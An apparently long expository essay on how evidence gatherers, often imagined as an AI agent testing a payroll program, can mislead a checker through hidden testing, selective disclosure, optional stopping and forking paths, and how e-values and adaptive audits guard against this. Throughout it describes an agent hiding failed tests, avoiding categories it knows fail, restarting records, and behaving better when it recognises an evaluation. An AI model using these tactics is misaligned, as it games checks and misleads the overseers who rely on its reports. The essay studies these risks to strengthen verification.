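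The following numbers fit an example in an earlier version of the paper, Herresthal (2020). The prior probability that a program is sound is 90%. The checker wants to release it if the probability is at least 80%, while the agent would release it if the probability is at least 50%. There is time for three tests, each right 70% of the time. One failed test lowers the probability to 79%, two lower it to 62% and three lower it to 41%.

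If testing is public, the agent runs no tests, and the checker releases every program based on the prior alone. The agent would want to know about three failures, since it would then want to hold the program too. But it avoids testing because after two failures the checker will hold the program whatever the third test shows, while the agent, at 62%, still wants a release.

If testing is hidden, the agent runs all three tests. It discloses the results if all three fail, and otherwise shows a single pass. The checker releases the program when it sees the pass, because it can infer that the tests did not all fail. Out of 1,000 programs, 100 are faulty, and this procedure catches 34 of them but also holds 24 of the 900 sound ones. A checker with a threshold of 80% regards a wrongful release as four times as bad as a wrongful hold, so it gains overall, as does the agent.

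The result depends on the checker being willing to approve without any tests, the agent wanting rejection if the evidence is bad enough, and their standards being far apart. If their standards are close, the agent would run all the tests even in public, so secrecy only lets it suppress results on which the two disagree, which leaves the checker worse off. Herresthal also finds that when secrecy helps the checker, partial secrecy helps more. The checker does best by seeing the full record with a fixed probability, low enough that the agent is still willing to test.

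An AI agent that wants a release whether or not the program is sound does not meet these conditions. In Herresthal's 2022 model, hidden and public testing give the same result for such an agent. Her earlier version includes a case where hidden testing still helps the checker, but at the agent's expense. Suppose the program has a 30% chance of being sound, the checker releases it if that probability reaches 45%, and the agent can run two tests that are each right 70% of the time. With public testing, the agent stops if the first test passes, because that raises the probability to 50% and wins approval. With hidden testing, the agent would run both tests and show a pass if it had one. A single pass would then raise the probability to only 43%, so the checker requires two. This reduces the share of faulty programs released from 30% to 9%, and the share of sound ones from 70% to 49%. The checker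 gains overall because faulty programs are much more common in this example.

*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) goes further and finds that the receiver always prefers hidden evidence gathering in its model, where the sender may pay a third party to certify evidence. A checker gets any of these gains only if it allows for selection, so the naive checker in the three-of-ten example gets none. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) found that some people in a laboratory experiment partly neglected selection.

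### When the checker does not know the budget

In the two-test example, the checker knew how many tests the gatherer could run. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study the case where only the gatherer knows this limit. The gatherer first runs a public test of its own design. It can then run more tests in private, up to its limit, and disclose whichever results it likes.

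They illustrate the problem with a checker that has three possible actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the gatherer. For the payroll program, the actions could be to hold it, release it to a pilot group, and release it to everyone. The checker chooses the pilot if the probability that the program is sound is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the full release if it is higher.

Suppose the prior probability that a program is sound is 0.3. If the agent could promise to run nothing after the public test, its best design would, out of 100 programs, give a favourable result for all 30 sound ones and 60 of the 70 faulty ones. A program with a favourable result would then be sound with probability exactly 1/3, so the checker would run a pilot for all 90 of them. The agent's average payoff would be 1.8.

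But an agent with one more test can secretly find out whether the program is sound. If it is, the agent discloses the proof and gets a full release. Otherwise it says nothing and hopes to keep the pilot. Suppose the checker thinks there is an even chance that the agent has this extra test. Of the 30 sound programs, 15 now come with proof. The other 15 and all 60 faulty programs come without it, so a program without proof has a 20% chance of being sound, and the checker holds all of these programs. An agent that had no extra test loses the pilot too, because it cannot prove that it had none.

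If the checker knows the budget, the agent can prove that it is hiding nothing. With a budget of five extra tests, it can run five uninformative ones, such as coin tosses, and disclose every outcome. The checker then knows that the agent had no tests left to discover anything with. A fixed, visible budget therefore makes the agent more persuasive, which the checker does not always want. When the number of tests is unlimited, Dai and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the agent reveals the whole truth in its public test, because the checker would treat anything less as a sign of concealment. The agent's average payoff is then only 0.9.

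The general result is that the gatherer loses part of its payoff if it still has something to gain from a further favourable result after its best public test, and if the checker considers many different budgets reasonably likely. If the checker is almost sure of the budget, there is an equilibrium in which the gatherer loses almost nothing.

The first condition does not hold for Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. Once the judge is willing to convict, the prosecutor has nothing more to gain, so he has no reason to investigate further in secret. The same is true of an agent whose checker can only release or hold, so the checker's doubts about hidden follow-up tests need not reduce the agent's influence.

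Lou shows how a gatherer who can hide results can regain credibility by choosing a more accurate test. A professor wants a pay rise from a dean, who gives a small one if the probability that his research is good is at least 2/5 and a large one if it is at least 4/5. The prior is 1/5. The professor must disclose his results in order, but he can leave out the latest ones. If the dean saw every test, the professor's best test would wrongly favour 3/8 of bad researchers and earn them a small rise. If the professor tests in private, the dean would suspect that he got such a result, then failed a harder test and hid the failure. The professor does better with a test that wrongly favours only 1/16 of bad researchers, because a favourable result then earns the large rise and he has no reason to run another test.

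*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026; model first circulated in 2025) also removes the public test. All testing is private, the checker doesn't know how many tests the gatherer can run, and the gatherer chooses which results to disclose. The paper proves that if the gatherer always wants approval and can always run at least one test, it can still do as well as if it had committed to a public test.

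In their example, the prior is 1/2 and the threshold is 3/4, so the public limit on approvals is 2/3. Suppose that after each test there is an even chance that the gatherer can't run another. Its test always favours good products and wrongly favours bad ones 20% of the time. The gatherer repeats the test as often as it can and shows one favourable result if it gets any. A third of bad products eventually produce one, so the checker approves all the good products and a third of the bad ones, which is 2/3 of the total. If there had been only one test, a favourable result would mean an 83% chance that the product is good. Because the gatherer may have repeated the test, the checker lowers this to 75%, which just meets the threshold.

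A naive checker would do worse. The gatherer could use a test that wrongly favours a third of bad products each time, since the checker would take one favourable result to mean that the product is exactly 75% likely to be good. If the gatherer repeated the test, half of the bad products would win approval.

Arieli and Stewart's result covers the three-action case, where Dai and colleagues find that the gatherer loses. The results differ because the papers make different assumptions about how the checker may treat unexpected evidence. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the checker can respond to an unexpected proof that the product is good by believing the product is bad, which deters the gatherer from looking for such a proof. Dai and colleagues require the checker to accept the proof. Arieli and Stewart show that, under a similar requirement, their result needs essentially the same condition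 as Dai and colleagues' result. Dai and colleagues' assumption is the realistic one for a checker made of fixed code that accepts any valid proof.

### A gatherer that already knows the answer

The gatherers in these models start out knowing no more about the claim than the checker. But *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) points out that a drug company has usually learned something from internal research and animal tests before a public trial begins. Likewise, an AI agent that wrote the payroll program may know where it fails.

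Suppose payslips fall into ten categories, and a faulty program fails on exactly one of them. The checker sees every test and result, and believes that the agent picks categories at random. A faulty program would then have a 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%, chance of passing 30 tests, so 30 passes raise the checker's probability that the program is sound from 30% to 91%. But if the agent knows the bad category and avoids it, every faulty program passes all 30 tests. With a threshold of 90%, the checker releases all of them, compared with the public limit of 4.8%. The untested category might not look suspicious, since 30 random tests miss at least one category 37% of the time.

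A checker that realises the agent is informed can treat the choice of tests as evidence. An agent that knows the program is sound loses nothing by testing all ten categories, so an untested category is a reason to suspect a fault. This is the unravelling argument applied to the choice of tests instead of the disclosure of results. Dye's objection also applies. If the agent may not know where the fault is, or may not have had time to test all ten categories, an untested category is weaker evidence of a fault. To draw the inference at all, the checker also has to know that the ten categories exist.

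The decision to stop testing also becomes a signal. An uninformed agent stops as soon as the posterior reaches the threshold. An agent that knows the program is sound expects further tests to go well and can continue with little risk, so a checker may become suspicious of an agent that stops as soon as it can.

Eduardo Perez-Richet (2014) and Frédéric Koessler and Vasiliki Skreta (2023) study gatherers whose private information bears on what the checker should do. In Koessler and Skreta's model, the gatherer learns the truth before committing to a test. Arieli and Stewart list this model among those where the gatherer typically cannot do as well as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who chooses his investigation before knowing whether the defendant is guilty. That comparison assumes the checker draws the right inference from the choice of test.

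Private knowledge also weakens the case for hidden testing. The earlier version of Herresthal's paper describes a 2018 model by Maarten Janssen in which the agent knows the truth from the start, and the decision-maker draws conclusions from whether the agent starts testing at all. In this model, the decision-maker never does better when testing is hidden, because the agent already knows the truth and needs no encouragement to learn it.

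### Selecting from other people's studies

A gatherer can steer a verifier without running any tests if it can choose among results that others have already produced. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the strategy the tobacco industry used to influence policymakers about the health risks of its products. The industry promoted independent research that supported its position, and it also funded further research and published the results selectively. The paper argues that both methods can be extremely effective, even when policymakers update rationally on all the evidence available to them.

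A small calculation shows how the first method can work. Suppose 20 independent teams study a harmful product, each with a 70% chance of reaching the right answer, and 14 find harm while six do not. A policymaker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the product is harmful. She follows three of the teams, two of which found harm, and her estimate rises to 70%. The industry then sends her the other five studies that found no harm. She now has two studies that found harm and six that did not, and if she treats them as if no one had selected them, her estimate falls to 3%.

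All eight studies are genuine, and the industry did not influence any of them. Checking each one for fraud or bad methods, or rerunning the analysis on the original data, would not help her. She would need to know that 20 teams had studied the question, or at least that the five studies came from someone who would not have sent her the other kind.

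## The mathematics of stopping when results look good

Many checkers have no prior. A company that compares two versions of a program, for example, will usually apply a significance test, which doesn't require an estimate of how likely the claim was to begin with. The limit of prior divided by threshold, which protects a Bayesian checker under public testing, does not apply to such a test. A gatherer can defeat the test by choosing when to stop, even if the checker sees every result.

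### Repeated looks at a 5% test

Suppose the payroll agent wants the checker to conclude that the new version of the program runs at a different speed from the old one. The checker starts from the null hypothesis that the two versions are equally fast on average, and rejects it only if the results would be very unlikely if it were true. The agent times both versions on n batches of payslips. The checker then calculates z, the average difference divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference in an average of n results. The checker declares a difference if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which happens 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true.

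The 5% false-alarm rate is correct if the agent fixes n in advance. If the agent instead checks z after every batch and stops the first time it passes 1.96, each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm at some look |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.4% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 50 | 32.0% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated error rates of this kind in 1969. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces their figures for 10 to 100 looks, and *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (Mayo, 2018) gives those for two and 1,000. The figure for five comes from the same calculation. An agent seeking a difference in one direction succeeds about half as often over these numbers of looks.

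Repeated looks inflate the error less when results are pass/fail. In Ludbrook's table the error rate is 5.5% after ten looks and 22.7% after 100. A handful of passes and failures can produce only a few different totals, so the checker usually has to use a cut-off with an error rate below 5%.

If everyone knows the number of looks beforehand, a stricter threshold at each look solves the problem. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts how McPherson worked out that ten looks at 1.07% each keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. For 20 looks the threshold is about 0.8%. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) describes a method for companies that test two versions of a product on their users. It requires significance at several looks instead of one, which allows a less strict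 threshold at each.

With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is certain. Suppose the agent has failed so far and next looks when it has 100 times as much data. The old results then contribute only a tenth of the old z to the new one, so the new z is almost a fresh draw. The chance that it lies beyond 1.96 is at least 4.8%, whatever happened before. If the agent keeps multiplying its data by 100, it gets endless such chances and will eventually succeed. The same reasoning applies to a threshold of 1% or 0.1%, so no constant threshold is safe against an agent that can keep looking forever. Success may take a great many looks, though, since 1,000 looks bring the false-alarm rate only to 53%.

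Persistence does no harm when the evidence is conclusive. Mayo gives the example of trying one key after another until a lock opens. The number of keys tried doesn't make it less certain that the last one fits.

### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians think this problem is an artefact of significance tests, because the verdict of such a test depends on what the agent would have done if the results had been different. Suppose the agent compares the two versions 12 times, and the new one is faster nine times, with its third loss coming last. If the agent had planned 12 comparisons, the relevant figure is the chance of nine or more wins if the versions were equally fast, which is 7.3% and not significant. If the agent had planned to stop at the third loss, the relevant figure is the chance of needing at least 12 comparisons, which is 3.3%, so the same 12 results are significant.

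Bayes' rule gives the same posterior under either plan. If the new version wins each comparison with probability θ, this exact sequence of results has probability θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under both plans, because the plan determines only whether the agent continues, and the agent bases that decision on results that the checker can see. The likelihood ratio between any two values of θ is therefore also the same.

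Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded in *Psychological Review* in 1963 that a researcher may keep gathering results until they settle the question, or may stop simply because the budget is spent. The Bayesian I. J. Good, whom Mayo quotes, joked that a significance tester can cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when ahead.

A Bayesian checker is also harder to wear down. Mayo describes a researcher who keeps adding trials until z reaches 1.96, which finally happens at trial 169. A significance tester who ignores the earlier looks would announce a difference. Now take a Bayesian who compares "no difference" with the hypothesis that there is one, and who expects a real difference to be about as large as the spread of single results (more exactly, to follow a normal distribution with that standard deviation). The likelihood ratio in favour of a difference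 is

exp(z²n / (2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1),

which is 0.52 for z = 1.96 and n = 169. The evidence favours "no difference" by almost two to one. An average over 169 trials has a small standard error, so a z of 1.96 corresponds to a difference of only 0.15 on this scale, and the Bayesian expected a real difference to be larger.

In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the record of a 1959 forum, the medical statistician Peter Armitage agreed that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against Bayesian methods. If an investigator deliberately stopped on reaching a large enough departure from the hypothesis, he said, then "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that."

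Armitage asked whether a persistent investigator could fool a Bayesian too. Suppose the checker starts by treating every difference in speed, from minus infinity to infinity, as equally likely. Its posterior probability that the new version is faster then depends only on z, and is 97.5% when z = 1.96. An agent that keeps testing until z reaches 1.96 is certain to make the checker 97.5% confident that the new version is faster, even if the two versions are equally fast.

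Savage replied that if the checker compares a true hypothesis with one fixed rival, the chance that the evidence ever favours the rival by r to one is at most 1/r. Mayo calls this a sleight of hand, because Armitage's example has infinitely many rivals. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld gave a fuller answer in 1996. If the checker's prior probabilities add up to one, nobody can be sure in advance of leading it to a given conclusion that it does not already hold, because its average posterior equals its prior. This result does not apply to Armitage's prior, because the total of that prior is infinite.

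An ordinary prior still protects the checker only on average over the cases that the prior describes. Suppose the prior spreads its probability smoothly over possible differences in speed, so that a difference of exactly zero has no probability. Edits that leave the speed unchanged, such as renaming variables, are common in practice, and for any of them an agent with unlimited time can bring the checker to 97.5% confidence that the new version is faster. A checker that knows about this problem could prevent it by giving "no difference" some probability, as the Bayesian in the 169-trial example did.

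Armitage raised the same worry about priors in his dispute with the Bayesian Frank Anscombe, who declared in a 1963 review of Armitage's book on sequential trials that "Sequential analysis is a hoax". In an interview, *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop*, Armitage (2013) recalled replying that he doubted whether science would gain from pressing researchers to put numbers on their usually vague prior beliefs. The doubt is more serious for automatic checkers, which often use a default prior that someone chose for convenience. *Optional stopping with Bayes Factors* traces the belief that Bayesian tests stay valid under optional stopping to Dennis Lindley, to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, and to Edwards and colleagues. The checker's arithmetic does stay valid, but whether a stated 97.5% is right 97.5% of the time depends on how well the prior matches the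 programs that actually arrive.

So the stopping plan adds nothing to a complete public record, as the Bayesians say, provided the agent knew no more than the record contains. But Armitage was right to want a limit on error that holds when the null hypothesis is true and doesn't require trusting a prior. That limit is more valuable when the agent is untrusted, because the agent may be able to pick cases where the prior is wrong.

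### Evidence as a bet

E-values give a checker the kind of limit Armitage wanted while allowing it to stop at any time. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is easiest to understand as the result of a bet.

A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and suspects that a coin favours heads. Each head multiplies the stake by 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1. After two tosses the four equally likely stakes are 1.44, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.64, which also average 1. The average stays at 1 however many tosses the gambler makes and whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop. A gambler who stops at the first profit wins often, but rare long losing runs cancel the gains.

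The stake after each toss is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is an e-value whenever the betting stops. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and a large stake is evidence against it. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the e-process ever reaches c is at most 1/c, a result called Ville's inequality (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026, *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*).

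Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the stake reaches 20, and let q be the chance that this ever happens. The average final stake is at least 20q, because the stake is at least 20 when this happens and never negative otherwise. The average is also at most 1, so q is at most 1/20.

A checker that rejects the null hypothesis when the stake reaches 20 therefore makes a false rejection at most 5% of the time, no matter how often anyone looks at the results or why they stop. In the coin example, the fastest way to reach 20 is 17 heads in a row, since 1.2¹⁷ is about 22.

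If the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, the stake typically grows by about 2% per toss and reaches 20 after roughly 150 tosses. The multipliers suit this coin exactly because they are the likelihood ratios 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5, so the stake is the number by which a Bayesian would multiply the odds in favour of a 60% coin over a fair one. The two schools calculate the same quantity in this case, and Savage's limit of 1/r is Ville's inequality. They differ when the null hypothesis covers many possibilities. Polson and colleagues point out that a Bayesian likelihood ratio is then an e-value on average over the prior, but not necessarily for every possibility the null hypothesis allows.

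The gambler may change the bet before each toss, or switch to another coin, as long as the average multiplier for the next toss is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) notes that the choice may depend on all earlier results and on outside information, and that nobody has to write down the stopping rule in advance. The paper also shows that the method is formally equivalent to designs that medical statisticians developed more than 30 years ago for changing a trial partway through. An agent that picks each test based on the result of the last one fits this framework well.

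An e-process lets researchers stop whenever they like, but it often makes real effects harder to detect because it uses less than the permitted 5% chance of a false positive. Medical designs usually aim to use all of it. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of two groups with no real difference between them and checked the data 100 times in each study. An unadjusted 5% test gave a false positive in 37.6% of the studies, and their e-value procedure gave one in 2.2%. Brannath and Fischer see a benefit in the unused allowance, because a study that ends short of the threshold with an e-value of 8 can be resumed later and the 8 multiplied by the e-value from the new data.

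### What the guarantee leaves out

Ville's inequality covers a single record from its first test to its last. An agent can continue a record for as long as it likes, but it must not drop one that is going badly and start another with a fresh stake of 1.

Suppose the payroll agent makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of a false success, and shows the checker only the best. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one does, its record looks flawless because every test in it is genuine, the stake did reach 20, and the checker can confirm each step of the calculation.

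If the checker knows about all 20 attempts, it can average their e-processes, which amounts to splitting the original stake of 1 equally among the attempts. The average is also an e-process, so the 5% limit still applies. If one attempt reaches 20 and the rest fall to almost nothing, the average is about 1, which is no evidence. A single successful attempt would have to reach 400 to bring the average to 20.

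The parts need not be equal. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the checker can announce that the first counts for a half, the second for a quarter, the third for an eighth and so on. These weights never add up to more than one. If only the third attempt does well, it has to reach 160, because an eighth of 160 is 20. If the attempts run one after another and each uses new data, the checker can instead multiply their final stakes, which is the same as not allowing restarts. Attempts that end at 0.1 and 20 then give a combined stake of 2.

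All these remedies need a complete count of the attempts, so they work when testing is public but fail when it is hidden. The same limit applies when an agent measures 20 things and reports only the most striking, which Patra and Jha warn also invalidates a guarantee.

Ville's inequality also assumes that each test is valid, meaning that its multiplier averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, given everything that has happened so far. Suppose a program on the borderline of acceptability passes half of all payroll tests, so each test behaves like a toss of the fair coin. If the agent finds one test that the program passes and submits that test 17 times, a careless checker multiplies 17 factors of 1.2 and gets about 22. Only the first pass was evidence, because the other 16 were bound to follow.

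Inside knowledge has a similar effect, because an agent that knows which tests the program will pass can make the multiplier 1.2 every time. The checker can guard against this by letting the agent choose a group of payslips and then drawing one from the group at random.

A badly chosen null hypothesis can make the guarantee useless even when every test is valid. If the null hypothesis is that the program is sound, and the checker releases the program unless it can reject this, the 5% limits how often the checker holds back sound programs, not how often it releases unsound ones. An agent that wants a release needs only to run a few easy tests and stop, because the checker will then have too little evidence to reject the null hypothesis.

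The null hypothesis should therefore be the verdict the gatherer does not want. If the checker assumes that the program is faulty until the evidence is strong enough to reject this, the program stays on hold when an agent stops early. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) set up their tests this way in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, where they choose settings for AI systems, such as how confident a system must be before it acts alone. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that the true risk exceeds a limit, and they certify only the settings for which they can reject it.

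For the payroll program, the null hypothesis could be that at least 1% of payslips are wrong. The checker draws payslips at random, and the boldest bet multiplies the stake by 1/0.99 for each correct one and reduces it to zero at the first error. The stake passes 20 after 299 correct payslips in a row. A checker that expects a few errors would bet less boldly and need more payslips. The agent cannot reduce the number needed by choosing when to stop.

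But this result concerns the average payslip. If employees who change tax code mid-month make up half a percent of the payroll, the program could get every one of their payslips wrong and still meet the standard. Random draws are also slow to find such a group, so testers prefer to search for it deliberately.

### Two opposed hypotheses in an AI audit

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use e-processes to work out what this kind of targeted search can establish. They observe that people who test AI systems often collect only 10 to 50 cases, choosing each based on earlier results and stopping when they see fit. These cases can't show the system's average accuracy, because the tester looked for difficult ones.

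In their setting, an auditor examines a system that answers questions or processes documents. At each step the auditor picks a group of inputs, draws one at random, and has the system's answer scored as right or wrong. A failure mode is a group that makes up at least a given share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's accuracy is below a required level q. The auditor does not have to name the groups in advance.

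Zhou and colleagues test two opposed null hypotheses.

- The model's null is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system is not robust.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's own strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m tests and stay with it from then on. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

To test the model's null, the auditor bets that the system will do worse than q. Suppose q is 85% and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a right one by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the group's accuracy is exactly 85%, the average multiplier is 1, and if it is higher, the average is below 1. If the accuracy is 60%, the stake typically reaches 20 times its starting value after about 16 cases. Small audits can therefore give firm results once the auditor has found the right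 group.

A fixed bet is inefficient when the auditor does not know how bad the failure is, or spends the first 30 cases looking in the wrong place. To improve on it, Zhou and colleagues estimate the failure rate from earlier results and adjust the bet before each new case. They also divide the stake over all possible starting times, with weights that add up to one, so that losses during the search do not reduce the part that starts betting later. This is the same averaging that deals with restarts, except that here the auditor discloses every start.

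Before test m, an auditor who is about to find a failure mode can have the same record as one who never will. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can tell the two apart at that stage with a probability above its permitted error rate. To test the auditor's null, their procedure therefore waits until test m and then bets that the groups the auditor is choosing meet the required level. The audit ends when either stake reaches 20. The two null hypotheses cannot both be true, because a strategy cannot settle on a failure mode that does not exist. The overall chance of wrongly rejecting either is therefore at most 5%, without dividing the 5% between them.

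The model's null and the auditor's null can both be false. This happens when the system has a failure mode that the auditor never finds, so the system passes the audit without being robust. The duality theorem rules this out if the auditor's strategy eventually settles on failing groups whenever a failing group exists. Under that condition, as the budget grows without limit, the model's null is true exactly when the auditor's null is false, so passing the audit means that the system is robust. The proof is that the auditor can settle on a failing group only if one exists, and the condition guarantees that it will settle on one if one exists.

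Random sampling combined with a model that learns where the system errs can meet this condition, and so can several standard search algorithms. But the theorem assumes an unlimited budget, so it does not show how many tests a given auditor needs. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring an auditor's quality to future work.

Their first experiment used 448 difficult science questions with simulated right and wrong answers, so they knew where the failures were. They set q at 85% and simulated four systems, one with no failure mode and three that were weak in chemistry. Accuracy in chemistry was between 25% and 40% in the worst of the three and between 60% and 77% in the mildest. They ran each audit 100 times with at most 250 cases. One auditor divided its tests evenly over known groups. Another used 30 extra cases to plan where to test and then kept to that plan. An adaptive auditor retrained a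 small neural network after every answer and tested next where the network predicted the lowest accuracy. An "oracle" auditor was given the failing group from the start.

The adaptive auditor found failures much more often than the two with fixed plans, and it did best with both improvements to the bet. The oracle could finish in 15 to 25 cases. When there was no failure mode, the audits passed the system at high rates, and no method falsely reported a failure. Better auditors needed more cases to pass a sound system because they kept finding the groups where the system came closest to failing.

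The auditors with fixed plans also frequently passed systems that were weak in chemistry. Each time, the test correctly rejected the auditor's null hypothesis, which was false because those plans were not going to settle on the failing group. Zhou and colleagues warn that people may mistake such a pass for evidence of robustness.

In a second experiment they audited a language model that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from hospital notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories. The model agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the worst category, and 11 categories fell below the required 83%. The adaptive auditor was not given the accuracy of any category, but learned to concentrate on the weak ones. The version with both improvements again detected the failure most often and with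 the fewest notes among the methods that were not told which categories were weak.

None of these auditors was trying to reach a particular verdict. A hostile auditor would have much less power to condemn a robust system than to get a system passed. If someone else draws the cases at random from each group, an auditor that wants to condemn a robust system has at most a 5% chance of doing so, whichever groups it picks. An auditor that wants the system to pass can avoid chemistry. Suppose the system answers 95% of biology and physics questions correctly, and the bet against the auditor's null is on that accuracy. The stake then typically reaches 20 about 60 cases after betting starts, and the system passes without being tested on chemistry, which makes up 42% of the questions.

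Both results are weaker when auditors write their own test cases, as AI agents often do. A failure they find is still real, but it may affect a group smaller than 5% of real inputs. A pass covers only the kinds of cases the auditor tends to produce. Zhou and colleagues recommend describing such an audit in terms of the process that generated the cases. For the payroll agent, that would mean reporting that the program handles the payslips the agent invented.

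## What human research shows about flexible analysis and rules against it

For decades, many scientific journals have acted as verifiers with a fixed rule, in practice asking for a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers decide what to measure, whom to exclude, how to analyse the data and when to stop, and the journal usually sees only the analysis they submit. Science therefore has a long record of people choosing evidence when they have a stake in the outcome and the verifier can't see what else they tried. Most of these researchers were honest and had limited time, though, while an AI that gathers evidence may be neither honest nor short of time.

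### Four ordinary choices

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much a few routine choices can raise the false-positive rate. They simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, starting with two groups of 20 people. A researcher who runs one planned test on such data gets a false positive 5% of the time. They then allowed some flexibility in the analysis and counted how often at least one analysis was significant in 15,000 simulated samples.

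| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes and test either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Test after 20 people per group and, if the result is not significant, add 10 per group and test again | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two of them, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
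| The outcome and sample-size choices together | 14.4% |
| Those two and the gender choice | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each choice alone adds at most eight percentage points to the false-positive rate, but together they add 56 because they can be combined in many ways. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four comparisons of conditions make 72 possible analyses. If these were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 97.5% of the time. The actual rate is lower because the analyses share most of their data.

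Even with a stricter threshold of 1%, using all four freedoms gives a false-positive rate of 21.5%. An AI agent can also try far more than 72 analyses. If it runs 1,000 independent ones, it has a 63% chance of at least one false positive even at a threshold of 0.1%.

The simulations don't measure how often researchers use these freedoms, but Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted deciding whether to collect more data after looking at their results. A researcher who does this by starting with 10 people per group, testing after each additional person per group and giving up at 50 gets a false positive 22% of the time.

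Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to produce evidence for an impossible claim, that listening to a song can make people younger. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. They reported that, after controlling for the age of each student's father, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates (p = 0.040).

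Everything in that report was true, so a checker that verified every birth date would have found no errors. But the report left a lot out. The experiment had a third song and 34 participants, who answered a dozen questions, including how much they would enjoy eating at a diner. The researchers analysed the data after roughly every 10 participants and had not decided in advance when to stop. Without the control for father's age, the difference was smaller and far from significant (p = 0.33).

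### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the same problem affects researchers who run a single analysis and have no wish to mislead anyone. A researcher looks at the data, makes sensible decisions about what to exclude and compare, and runs one test. The forking paths are the other analyses the researcher would have run, based on equally sensible decisions, if the data had been different.

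Suppose the payroll agent times two versions of the program on weekly-paid and on monthly-paid staff, plots both sets of results, and runs a significance test only on the group where the difference looks larger. Although the agent runs only one test, if the versions are equally fast, the larger of two independent differences passes the 5% threshold with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. An agent that tested both groups and reported the better result would have the same error rate. The 5% guarantee describes how a procedure behaves over all the data that might have occurred, and choosing a group after seeing the results is a different procedure from planning to test the weekly-paid staff all along.

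One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study by Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. In reply to criticism, Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis and had not searched the data for a pattern. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that many patterns would have supported the hypothesis, including a difference in red alone, in pink alone, only among students or only among older women. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Either team could have used the other's rule and cited precedent for it.

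This argument depends on what researchers would have done with different data. Bayesians object to this dependence in significance tests, but Gelman and Loken answer that anyone who relies on a p-value has already accepted it. They also doubt researchers who say they planned every detail, because those researchers could have registered their plans and did not. Gelman and Loken's examples do not measure how much the forking paths inflate error, and they do not claim that the published findings are all false.

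A complete log of the tests an agent ran may contain only one test, so a checker also needs either a rule that the agent fixed before seeing the data or enough of the raw data to try the other analyses itself. Unlike a human researcher, an AI agent can be rerun on data that did not occur. A company can give fresh copies of the agent many datasets with no real difference in them and count how often it reports one. The count is informative as long as the agent doesn't recognise the exercise and behave better than usual.

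### Many teams, one dataset

Giving the same data to many researchers is another way to see the analyses that a single researcher did not run. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams with 61 analysts whether football referees are more likely to send off players with dark skin than players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 146,028 player-referee pairs.

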